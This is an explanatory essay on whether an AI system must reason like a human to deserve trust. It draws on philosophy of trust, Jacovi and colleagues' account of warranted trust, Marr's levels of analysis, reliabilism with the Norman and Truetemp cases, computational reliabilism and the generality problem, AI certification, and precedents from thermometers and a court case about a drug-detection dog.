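# Does AI have to think like a human to deserve our trust?

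## What the question asks: trust, warrant and likeness to human thinking

People act every day on information they cannot check themselves. It comes from other people, instruments such as thermometers, trained animals such as sniffer dogs and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do tasks that usually require human intelligence. Of these sources, only other people reason roughly like the person relying on them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can have good grounds for trusting an AI system whose inner workings have little in common with human thought.

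Suppose a program reads a scan of a patient's lung and marks one spot as an early cancer. The doctor looks at the same scan and sees nothing wrong. A biopsy would probably settle the matter, but it carries risks, and the doctor has to decide whether to order one. The doctor can't repeat the program's calculation by hand, but might be justified in acting on its output if the program has a good record, if its makers can show which features of the image it responds to, or if it reads scans in much the way a good radiologist does.

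### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. The modern discussion starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trust also involves depending on the other person's good will, which makes betrayal possible. People can also keep relying on someone they no longer trust. Customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may have no choice but to go on buying there. Katherine Hawley later replaced good will with commitment. On Hawley's account, to trust people is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. We rely on a bookshelf to stay on the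 wall, but we don't blame it for falling because it has made no commitment.

On either account, we can at most rely on a machine. Some philosophers therefore dismiss trust in AI as "conceptual nonsense". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) quotes that phrase but points out that ordinary speakers don't share the objection. In one study it describes, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

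C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, defends a form of trust that extends to objects. To trust something in this way is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Climbers who trust a rope stop thinking about it, whereas someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it before each step, and so does not trust it. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust alongside the kind directed at people. It can apply to AI systems too, but it is dangerous to leave a system unquestioned once it has begun to fail. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper that applies Nguyen's account to AI, therefore pairs trust with vigilance, a readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction appear.

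The doctor's problem remains whichever side of this dispute is right. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as responsibility, commitment or goodwill. Reliance alone means acting on the expectation that something will perform, without attributing goodwill or responsibility to it. Even someone who thinks a machine could never supply the extra factor has to say when relying on one is sensible.

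### Warranted trust

The most useful definition for that purpose comes from computer science. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) begins with a "contract", an explicit statement of what the user counts on the system to do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do what the contract states. The contract has to be explicit because a program might detect cancer well in patients like those it learned from but poorly in others. Trust also requires risk, so a user who already knows the answer and doesn't depend on the program is not trusting it.

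Trust is then *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. We can test this by asking whether the user's trust would change if someone changed the system's ability to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a system because its interface is polished. That trust may turn out to be correct, since good interfaces and good predictions often go together in projects with enough funding for both. But it would not change if someone secretly made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, so it is unwarranted even when the system is excellent.

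The definition also suggests a way to test how much trust is warranted. Researchers can measure how much people trust a system, change its real trustworthiness by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measure trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues concede that little work of this kind exists, though they cite one experiment that found even data scientists prone to unwarranted trust.

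This is narrower than philosophers' usual sense of "warranted" trust, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes broadly to include trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible. The causal sense has a large advantage here because it draws attention to how a user would learn that a program has changed. If a software update degraded the cancer program last night, and the doctor's confidence rests on a trial from last year, the doctor will stay just as confident until new results come in. The link between the program's performance and the doctor's confidence exists, but it is slow. Anyone explaining when to trust AI has to identify a link of this kind and show that it holds. Resemblance to human thinking is one candidate, and it needs the same support as any other. Trusting a program merely because it *sounds* like a thoughtful colleague may be no more warranted than trusting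 the one with the polished screen.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways of gaining warranted trust and illustrate both with doctors. *Extrinsic* trust comes from observed performance. For example, a patient might trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or who graduated from a school with rigorous exams. Such trust can be no better than the evaluation behind it, so the test cases have to represent the cases in which the user will later depend on the system, and the score has to measure what the contract covers. Laypeople can also gain extrinsic trust by proxy, from experts who have examined the system.

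*Intrinsic* trust comes from the reasoning itself, as when a doctor supports a claim by citing respectable studies. It requires that the user understand the system's true decision process and that this process match the user's prior expectations of good reasoning on the task. Understanding alone is not enough, because a layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialised task without knowing whether the branches are right.

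The matching condition requires the model's process to meet the user's standard for it. People hold standards for processes they could not carry out, so the condition does not demand human-like thinking. A patient may be reassured by citations to studies they could not understand. One standard that Jacovi and colleagues mention is that a text classifier should not base its decision on the number of commas. This only rules something out, so countless mechanisms would satisfy it, most of them nothing like a human reader.

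People's ways of thinking often fall short of their own standards. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic finding that people more readily judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, although agreement has no bearing on validity. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chat assistants, show the same bias. Anyone who wants arguments checked properly should prefer a system without this bias, and that system would be less like its user.

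### Levels of likeness

The claim that a machine "works as human cognition does" is vague, because two systems can be alike in one respect and different in another. The standard way to distinguish these respects comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels. The most abstract level is the task, meaning what the device computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The second is the algorithm, together with how the device represents its inputs and outputs. The third is the physical implementation.

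Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. Its task is addition because shoppers expect that the order of the goods won't affect the total and that buying nothing will cost nothing. A child who adds from right to left and carries the extra digit may be using the same algorithm as the register, with brain tissue carrying it out instead of wires and transistors. A general-purpose computer does the same task but typically uses a different algorithm, converting the prices to binary, adding them in that form and converting the result back.

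The disagreement shows when things go wrong. A child may forget to carry, while a computer that stores prices as binary fractions can be slightly off because one tenth has no exact finite form in binary, an error children don't make. Marr argued more generally that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or given too little information. He and Tomaso Poggio used this point to criticize their own work. Their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes did not fit the evidence from perception experiments, and a second fitted better, although their theory of the task had stayed the same.

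Likeness of errors should therefore be considered alongside Marr's levels. It also has practical value for users, because where a model's errors fall can matter as much as how many there are. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but whose correct answers cluster in certain groups of applicants. A loan officer can make use of the model only by learning this pattern, which the overall score doesn't show.

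Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. A person who counts one letter at a time has no reason to do so much worse at 29. They attribute the gap to GPT-4's training, which consisted largely of predicting the next piece of text, because "30" appears in writing more often than "29". Similarly, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

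Yet the same model also made some of the errors people make. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not should add up to one. GPT-4's estimates for logically related events systematically broke rules of this kind, in much the same pattern as people's estimates. So a model can resemble people on one task but not on another. A shared error does not prove a shared mechanism, since a model that learned from human writing might reproduce a human mistake by some other route.

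*Mechanistic similarity* is likeness in the internal steps and representations that produce an output, which is Marr's middle level. *Behavioural similarity* is likeness in the outputs themselves, including which cases a system gets wrong and how its performance carries over to new ones. Likeness of physical material hardly matters to the question, since we already trust cash registers though they are physically nothing like brains.

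### The necessity claim and the evidence claim

The view that AI ought to think like us can mean two different things. The *necessity claim* is that trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system works the way human cognition does. The *evidence claim* is that likeness to human cognition is one kind of evidence that a system is trustworthy, and that other evidence could replace it.

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that AI must think like a human to deserve trust, and binary arithmetic seems to be one. Shoppers and engineers have excellent reasons to trust a computer's sums, though nobody adds in binary in their head. A defender could narrow the claim to tasks of judgement, such as reading scans, where there is no agreed procedure to check the machine against. Refuting that version would take a separate counterexample, because arithmetic has an agreed procedure.

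None of this touches the evidence claim. A medical degree is a useful comparison. Someone could in principle diagnose well without one, and a patient could come to know it from years of good results. It remains true that a stranger with a degree is a better bet than a stranger without. In symbols, let *T* stand for a system's being trustworthy at some task, *L* for its working like a human mind, and *E* for everything else the user knows about it. The evidence claim is that, at least for some *E* that users are actually in a position to have,

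P(*T* | *L*, *E*) > P(*T* | *E*).

This inequality can hold even if a trustworthy system lacks *L*. To refute the evidence claim, one would have to show that likeness either adds nothing to the user's other evidence or is evidence against trustworthiness, as the bias about valid arguments suggests it sometimes might be.

The weaker claim can also limit trust nearly as much as the stronger one. If *E* were thin, because a system was new or its conditions of use had changed, and likeness were the only further evidence available, a user who lacked that evidence would have little basis for trusting the system.

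### Opacity

The doctor would need such evidence less if they could follow what the program did. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the standard definition of the obstacle, which he called epistemic opacity. A process is "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at ..." if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is *essentially* opaque if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce. They raise what he called an "anthropocentric predicament", the problem of how humans can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

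Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a weakness in the definition's phrase "epistemically relevant". A scientist may well know the outcome of each step if a simulation is divided into a few large ones, but if the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart discusses a revision by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in which a computation is, in effect, opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. Language models are opaque under either version. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps that lead to a model's output.

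Other people are opaque in this sense too. Neither a patient nor the radiologist can inspect what goes on in the radiologist's visual system. Being opaque is therefore different from being unlike a human, and AI systems tend to be both. A doctor might suppose that a human colleague's hidden process resembles their own, and that supposition can partly substitute for inspecting it. With the program, the doctor needs some other substitute for inspection, or a reason to think that inspection was never necessary.

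The main answers differ over what makes trust warranted. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it yields mostly true beliefs, so a well-tested program is enough. Under testimonial accounts, the answer depends on whether a doctor using a program to read lung scans can believe it as she would a colleague, or can only read it as she would a thermometer. Defenders of similarity reply that a mind unlike ours is liable to make errors that look radically wrong to people and that a success rate can hide. Some also argue that powerful AI agents would need human-like motives before anyone could safely trust them. Advocates of interpretability, the study of what computation inside a model produces its output, think that understanding a mechanism can make up for not sharing it. Others prefer to check outputs, and advise the doctor to test the spot on the lung instead of examining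 how the program works.

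## The reliabilist answer: a well-tested process is enough

Suppose the doctor's program has read thousands of scans and been right about nearly all of them. Reliabilists think this record can be enough to justify believing it about the next one. The theory goes back to Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to explain the standards people already use when they call a belief justified, not to propose new ones. We usually think badly of beliefs that come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, and well of beliefs that come from eyesight, memory or careful reasoning. Goldman's explanation is that the first processes often lead to false beliefs and the second mostly lead to true ones.

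*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) presents the simplest version of the theory, which holds that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, so one lucky success doesn't make it reliable. The paper quotes Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is little evidence that tomorrow's will be.

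The conditional doesn't describe how *m* works. A radiologist's visual system and a neural network have the same standing if they are right equally often on the same cases. The mechanism matters only through its effect on the proportion of true beliefs. If the theory is right, then, the necessity claim is false, though the evidence claim could still be true.

Goldman was writing about processes inside the believer's head, so to apply his theory to an AI program outside it, we have to treat the program's calculation and the doctor's acceptance of its output as parts of one process. This extension seems modest, but it causes problems later.

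According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, many philosophers came to see Goldman's paper as a turning point. Earlier theories had generally required believers to have reasons they could reflect on. A small child who sees a dog has no views about the accuracy of eyesight, but on Goldman's theory the child's belief is still justified. The best-known objections to reliabilism concern adults who also have no views about the accuracy of their source of belief, but whose source is much stranger than eyesight.

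### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it.

Keith Lehrer's later example replaces the unexplained power with a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, and it is. He has never wondered where these thoughts come from or checked one against a thermometer.

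BonJour argued that Norman's belief is unjustified because, from Norman's own point of view, it is true only by accident. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp does not know the temperature, and many philosophers would add that he isn't justified in believing it either. If they are right, a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief. Both beliefs also come from sources that are nothing like ordinary human faculties, so the examples might seem to show that a source has to be familiar before we can trust it.

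One reply adds a condition about *defeaters*, which are information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Goldman's original paper already included a similar condition, that a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable way of thinking available that would have led them to give it up. This explains why several other clairvoyants in BonJour's paper are not justified, since they keep their beliefs despite strong evidence against them. Norman is a harder case because he has no such evidence. Goldman later suggested that Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have seen some sign of it by now. But BonJour could stipulate that this is the first time the power has worked.

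Alvin Plantinga replies that the process must also be functioning properly, meaning that it works as it was designed to, by evolution or by a designer, in the kind of environment it was designed for. BonJour's story gives clairvoyance no such history. But the surgeon designed Truetemp's device to produce accurate beliefs, so a defender of proper function would have to explain why that sort of design doesn't count. AI systems would probably pass this kind of test. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers a version by Peter Graham on which a process can acquire its function through learning, and suggests that it covers systems trained to reduce their errors.

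Other philosophers concede more to BonJour and require evidence. In Juan Comesaña's version of reliabilism, which Buijsman describes, justification depends on whether believing *p* on the basis of a particular piece of evidence is a reliable process. Norman has no evidence, so his belief isn't justified. A stricter rule would require evidence that the source is reliable. This seems too strict as a rule for all beliefs, since the child who sees a dog has no such evidence.

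Sources like Norman's, though, seem to be missing evidence of their reliability. Suppose Norman writes down his next 200 hunches about the President's whereabouts, checks them against the newspapers and finds that 196 were right. His clairvoyance is as strange as before, but it would now be odd to call his next hunch unjustified. Truetemp could do the same with a thermometer. In both cases only the evidence has changed, which suggests that the strangeness of the mechanism was not the main problem.

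The causal definition of warranted trust leads to the same diagnosis. If Truetemp's device drifted by ten degrees, he would believe the wrong temperatures just as readily, because nothing connects his confidence to the device's accuracy. Checking the device against a wall thermometer would supply that connection. An AI system's user can be in the position of the Norman who kept records if somebody has tested the system and the user knows the results.

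The defender of similarity may still be right that familiar faculties deserve some trust by default, while unfamiliar ones have to earn it. We don't ask people to test their eyesight before they believe it, but we do want Norman to test his clairvoyance. This difference in default trust would put an AI system at a disadvantage at first, but not permanently.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek developed *computational reliabilism* to explain how scientists can be justified in believing the results of simulations whose steps nobody could check. They put "a reliable computer simulation" in place of *m* in Goldman's conditional. With that change alone, a scientist could be in Norman's position, justified by a simulation that happened to be reliable. They therefore also required that a researcher who thinks a method of checking the simulation is reliable be able to give reasons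 for thinking so.

They illustrate the need for this with Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. A simulation of it starts by scattering households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, no one should trust the results, however good the rest of the model is. So there has to be a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where it ends.

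They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. If they do, the shared result is less likely to be a quirk of any one model.
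- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Programming techniques have their own records of success and failure, which give some reason to trust or distrust new programs that use them.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists choose the assumptions behind the simulation and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range.

Their example of robustness compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into geographical groups connected by travel. Both predicted that the epidemic would peak at nearly the same time, but the second predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would be affected. The researchers traced this difference to the second model's assumption that people within a group mix evenly. Agreement between two different models is better evidence than running one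 model twice, although models that share a false assumption can still produce the same false result.

Durán and Formanek give the four sources different weights. They regard expert knowledge alone as rather weak, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation as stronger, because they rest on mathematics. The order can change with the subject. In climate science, data for validation are scarce, so researchers have to rely more on expert judgement.

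None of the four requires a program to reason as people do, but relying on expert judgement may still reward similarity to human thinking. If experts accept a result partly because they expected that kind of result, the program gains credit for agreeing with them. This is a sensible check on a simulation that predicts something absurd. It is much less helpful to the doctor whose program has marked a spot that looks harmless, because the program would be most valuable when it disagrees with experts and is right.

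In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, even though they can't follow its calculation. But this doesn't settle whether they should give that dose. For instance, a program may correctly detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, and doctors who accept this result can still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

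### Do explanations help?

Durán and Jongsma argue that requiring an explanation of dose-AI's outputs, as many researchers would prefer, leads to a regress. A second program, *P*, might explain an opaque algorithm, *A*, by producing, for example, a heatmap of which parts of a skin image led to a diagnosis of melanoma. Even if the heatmap looks convincing, the doctor needs a reason to think it shows what *A* actually did, because *P* might have left out an important variable or grouped the data misleadingly. If the doctor has to understand *P* before trusting it, *P* will need an explanation too, and so will any program that explains *P*.

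This is a good argument against accepting an explanation just because it looks right. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, since researchers could test *P* as they test *A*, for example by changing the parts of the image that *P* highlights and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Computational reliabilism also faces a regress, because its validation methods need justifying, and Durán and Formanek leave open where that chain of justification ends. An unfinished chain therefore can't count against explanations alone.

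Durán and Jongsma say that transparency can be a further indicator of reliability, and at one point they call it necessary but not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their main claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. The more defensible position is that an explanation is one piece of evidence among several and needs checking like the rest.

### Why a high score may not be enough

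*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) divides the indicators into three groups. The first is technical performance, which covers validation, robustness and the history of a technique. The second is scientific practice, meaning the expertise of the people involved and how well the program fits established knowledge. The third is social and includes debate among scientists and attempts to replicate results.

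A notorious program from 2016 shows why technical performance is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to classify faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no criminal convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, but strictly it is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen photograph from the "criminal" group as more likely to be criminal than one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

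Durán thinks that nobody would be justified in believing someone is a criminal because this program labeled them one. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, while the program used only facial features and had no connection to research on crime. Almost everyone will agree with his conclusion, but it is less clear that a reliabilist can give this reason for it. If the program correctly identified criminals in nearly every new case, the resulting beliefs would be justified on Goldman's simple theory, whatever criminologists thought of them.

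A reliabilist can better explain why a link to established science matters. It gives some reason to expect success beyond the test set. Durán says reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, not just a past record. A high score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence of reliability elsewhere, because the two sets may differ in ways that have nothing to do with crime.

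The other groups of indicators can also show that users misunderstand what a score means. Durán discusses a network that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia and rated people with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care those patients received. Doctors would naturally assume it compared patients who received the same care, and might send home people who needed treatment. Discussion with doctors could reveal this misunderstanding, but another accuracy test on the same records would not.

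Even a good program may be reliable only in some places. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had been successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. The mismatch doesn't prove that the program was wrong, but it shows why we may not be able to call a program reliable without saying where it is used.

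The severity of an algorithm's errors may matter as well as their number. Humphreys has objected that a few egregious errors can undermine an algorithm's reliability, even if they are rare. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies to this objection.

### The generality problem

In an invented example, a program classifies the scans of 1,000 patients and gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95%. One hundred of the patients belong to a group whose lungs look slightly different on a scan. The program is right for only 70 of them, compared with 880 of the other 900, or about 98%. The doctor's next patient belongs to the smaller group, and the program reports a cancer.

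The process that produced the doctor's belief is 95% reliable if we describe it as "believing this program", but 70% reliable if we describe it as "believing this program about a patient from this group". Both descriptions are true. We could add the patient's age and the make of the scanner, and get a different figure each time. Eventually the description would fit only this scan on this occasion, and the process would be 100% reliable if the program was right and 0% if it was wrong. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Until reliabilists can say which description counts, we can't use their theory to determine whether the doctor's belief is justified.

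The problem affects every kind of belief, but it is unusually visible in AI because we can measure a program's accuracy on any group we choose. Buijsman cites a 2018 study of programs that classified faces by gender. Their accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group that fared worst. The same can happen when people and programs work together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a team of a human and an AI can perform excellently overall while widening the gaps in error rates between groups.

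Buijsman argues that describing the process more narrowly doesn't work well as a solution. Most theories classify belief-forming processes by what goes on in the believer's mind. Because the doctor reads the output and believes it with every patient, these theories group all the cases together. James Beebe instead proposes dividing a process whenever some factor affects how often it is right. That would separate the two groups of patients, but critics have shown that there is no natural place to stop dividing.

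Suppose, for example, that someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them. The method gives the right answer only when *m* + *n* = *mn*, or equivalently (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) = 1, so it works only for 2 × 2. If we may divide the process wherever its success rate changes, one of the resulting processes is "multiplying 2 by 2 by adding", which is perfectly reliable. Every true belief would then come from a reliable process and every false one from an unreliable process, so the theory would no longer distinguish justified beliefs from lucky ones.

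### Measuring reliability over a small range

Buijsman proposes to keep the broad process and measure its reliability over a smaller range of cases. Image classifiers are unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. In one experiment, a classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions got 97% of possible poses wrong. Yet people seem to gain justified beliefs from using such systems on suitable images. If so, Buijsman argues, justification can't depend on how a classifier performs on every possible image.

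On this proposal, the relevant range depends on both the output and the input. The output limits it to beliefs with similar content. To judge a report of cancer, we look at cases in which the program reported cancer and cases in which it should have but did not. Leaving out the missed cancers would make the program look better than it is. The input then limits the range further, to cases that resemble the present one.

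Resemblance here can be a matter of calculation. One measure that Buijsman mentions adds up the differences between two cases on every recorded feature, after adjusting for how much each feature normally varies:

distance(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the value of feature *k*, such as a patient's age, and MADₖ is the typical distance of that feature from its median. Without the adjustment, a feature measured in large numbers, such as income, would outweigh one measured in small numbers. The range consists of all cases within a chosen distance of the present one.

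In the invented example, the doctor's patient would fall in a range made up mostly of the smaller group, so the relevant figure would be close to 70% and the doctor should hesitate. For most other patients it would be close to 98%. This seems right, and it avoids the trick with 2 × 2, because a range of similar problems would include 2 × 3 and 3 × 3, which the method gets wrong. Buijsman also requires that the system's success within the range not be accidental, and training on similar cases would help ensure this.

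The proposal leaves important choices open. Buijsman wants ranges that are "reasonably large, but not too large" but gives no rule for setting their size. Someone also has to decide which features count. If the difference between the two groups of patients isn't recorded, or hardly affects the distance, the calculation will mix them again. The features that seem important to people may also not be the ones that affect the program's errors. Buijsman reports cases in which changing a single pixel, too small a change for a person to care about, dramatically changed a classifier's output.

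Even so, measuring the program's reliability on a narrow range of cases is more useful to the doctor than a single overall score. Researchers can investigate how well the program does on cases like this one, whereas the question of how reliable it is in general has no answer. Measuring this way also shows that a large test may contain very little evidence about a particular patient. In the example, only 100 of the 1,000 scans came from the smaller group, and fewer still would have shown a cancer. A separate problem is that a good result on past cases may not hold for new ones.

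### Certification

Neither a busy doctor nor a patient can carry out these measurements. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that most people will need to rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are open to outside scrutiny. This is extrinsic trust by proxy. It gives lay users what Norman lacked, a reason to think the process is reliable, as long as they have good grounds for trusting the certifier.

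Schmidt and Blatt also think that computational reliabilism is wrong about what has to be reliable. In their view, the whole process that leads to someone's belief, including the user, must be reliable. Suppose a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's weaknesses will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for the engineer and an unreliable one for the novice. The final version of Durán's chapter, *Beyond Transparency* (2026), moves in this direction by attributing reliability to an "algorithmic system" that includes the practices surrounding the code.

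Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something that isn't solid. An officer who doesn't know this could see a clear map and assume the room is safe. Certifying the map's accuracy would not be enough, so they want certification to cover users' training too.

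In their view, how reliable a process must be depends on what is at stake. They borrow an example about someone who remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. That memory may be good enough if being wrong would mean a small fine, but not if it would mean disaster. Some philosophers deny that practical stakes can affect whether a belief is justified, but even they can agree that the stakes affect when it is sensible to act on the belief. An accuracy of 95% might be ample for deciding who should have a second scan but much too low for deciding who should have part of a lung removed.

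Certifiers would need some information about the inside of the system. Schmidt and Blatt ask developers to supply a "construction model", which lists the main components, how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This is far less than a full explanation of each output, but the certifier can use it to see where errors are likely. In some cases they would also ask for something like a clinical trial. So their version of computational reliabilism still requires some transparency, but to the certifier instead of the user.

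Certification can also help with the generality problem if the certificate lists results by group. A certificate that gave only the 95% figure for the invented program would mislead the doctor about the patient in the smaller group. With results for each group, the doctor would know to order another test. The certifier would also have to retest the program after each software update, or the doctor would be no better placed than Truetemp with a drifting device. If it withdraws approval when accuracy falls, it can keep the doctor's trust in line with the program's actual performance, but only for the groups and conditions it has tested.

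## Instruments and animals: sources we trust that do not think as we do

People already rely on thermometers and sniffer dogs, which don't think as people do, so AI would be an unusual case if trusting it required human-like thinking. This reliance doesn't by itself prove that such thinking is unnecessary, because people may trust these sources more than they should, so we have to look at what evidence they had for trusting them. We start with thermometers because scientists had to choose between rival designs before anyone knew the correct temperatures.

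### Thermometers before an agreed scale

Someone reading a thermometer sees how far a liquid has expanded and infers the temperature from a rule connecting the two. Testing that rule requires already knowing the temperature, which takes a thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, describes how scientists dealt with this circularity.

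Thermometer makers marked 0 at the temperature of melting ice and 100 at that of boiling water, and divided the space between them evenly. Their thermometers agreed at those two points, but ones filled with different liquids disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He mixed hot and ice-cold water in known proportions and calculated how warm the mixture should be. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the alcohol one 33.7, so mercury seemed the best. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton disputed this, and nobody could settle the matter without a thermometer they already trusted.

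Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, used a less demanding test. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test of "comparability". At about 350°C, two made from different kinds of glass differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault's air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C, even when he filled them with air at different densities.

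The test needs very little theory, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. But it can only rule thermometers out. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault showed the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals without proving it correct. All air thermometers might have been wrong in the same way, and two types of thermometer might have passed the test and still disagreed with each other.

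Theory later filled much of this gap. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the work an ideal heat engine could do, so the definition didn't depend on how any particular substance expands. Thomson and James Joule found by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes, according to the nineteenth-century paper *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*. Scientists already knew from Regnault's test which thermometers to reject, and Thomson's definition let them say what it meant for the remaining ones to be right.

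People had good reason to use thermometers and other instruments before they understood how they worked. Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not explain them. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH.

None of these instruments had to resemble a human faculty, and Regnault wasn't looking for the thermometer that worked most like our sense of warmth. Still, someone who thinks similarity is necessary for tasks of *judgement* could reply that a thermometer doesn't judge anything.

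### What a court accepted about a dog

A detection dog does something closer to judgement. It picks out one smell among many, and nobody can write down the procedure it follows.

In 2006 William Wheetley, a police officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door handle. American police may search a vehicle if they have "probable cause", roughly a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, though he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Wheetley later stopped Harris again, Aldo signalled again, and this time Wheetley searched and found nothing of interest.

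Florida's Supreme Court decided that to show Aldo, a drug-detection dog, was reliable, the police needed records of how often he had been wrong in the field. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which FindLaw reproduces, the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan argued that controlled tests are usually better evidence. If a dog on patrol misses some drugs, the officer probably won't search the car, so nobody will discover the mistake. If a search finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, since drugs can leave a smell behind. In a controlled test, the testers know where they hid the drugs, so they can tell when the dog is wrong.

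The Court therefore allowed judges to presume that an alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog in controlled tests, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. Defendants can challenge the tests, or argue that the officer cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. In Aldo's case, the state relied on a 120-hour course, a later refresher course and four hours of practice a week. This is the kind of evidence a reliabilist would ask for, and none of it concerns how a dog's brain recognises a smell.

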